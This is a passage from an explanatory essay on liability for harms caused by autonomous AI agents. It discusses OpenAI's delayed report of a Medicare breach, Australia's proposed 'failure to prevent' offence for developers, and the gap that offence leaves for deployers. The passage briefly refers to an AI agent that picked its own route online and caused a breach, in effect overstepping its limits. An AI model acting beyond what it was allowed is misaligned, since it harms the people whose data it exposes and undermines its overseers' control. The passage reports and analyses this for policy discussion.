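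OpenAI then waited until 10 September to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and used an email address meant for tips from the public. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. People decided when to send the email, so responsibility for this delay does not depend on how autonomous the AI was. The Australian side was slow too. Staff at Services Australia noticed the message after almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

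Australian officials have looked for a rule that would make it harder for developers to plead ignorance. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". In November, the government accepted recommendations that included one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit this offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

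This proposal resembles the amended fixing claim because a company would be responsible for failing to provide safeguards it should have provided, even if it didn't intend the harm. The agent's autonomy would not in itself excuse the company, but it could affect which safeguards were reasonable, since an agent that chooses its own route through the internet needs stronger limits than one that follows a fixed procedure.

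The proposed offence covers only developers. That would be enough for the Medicare breach, where OpenAI was also the deployer and the user, but in the glove case it would leave out the procurement office, which had the clearest opportunity to prevent the purchase. The offence probably would not apply to the Medicare breach anyway, since criminal laws rarely apply to past conduct. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had not opened a criminal investigation or received a formal report of a crime.
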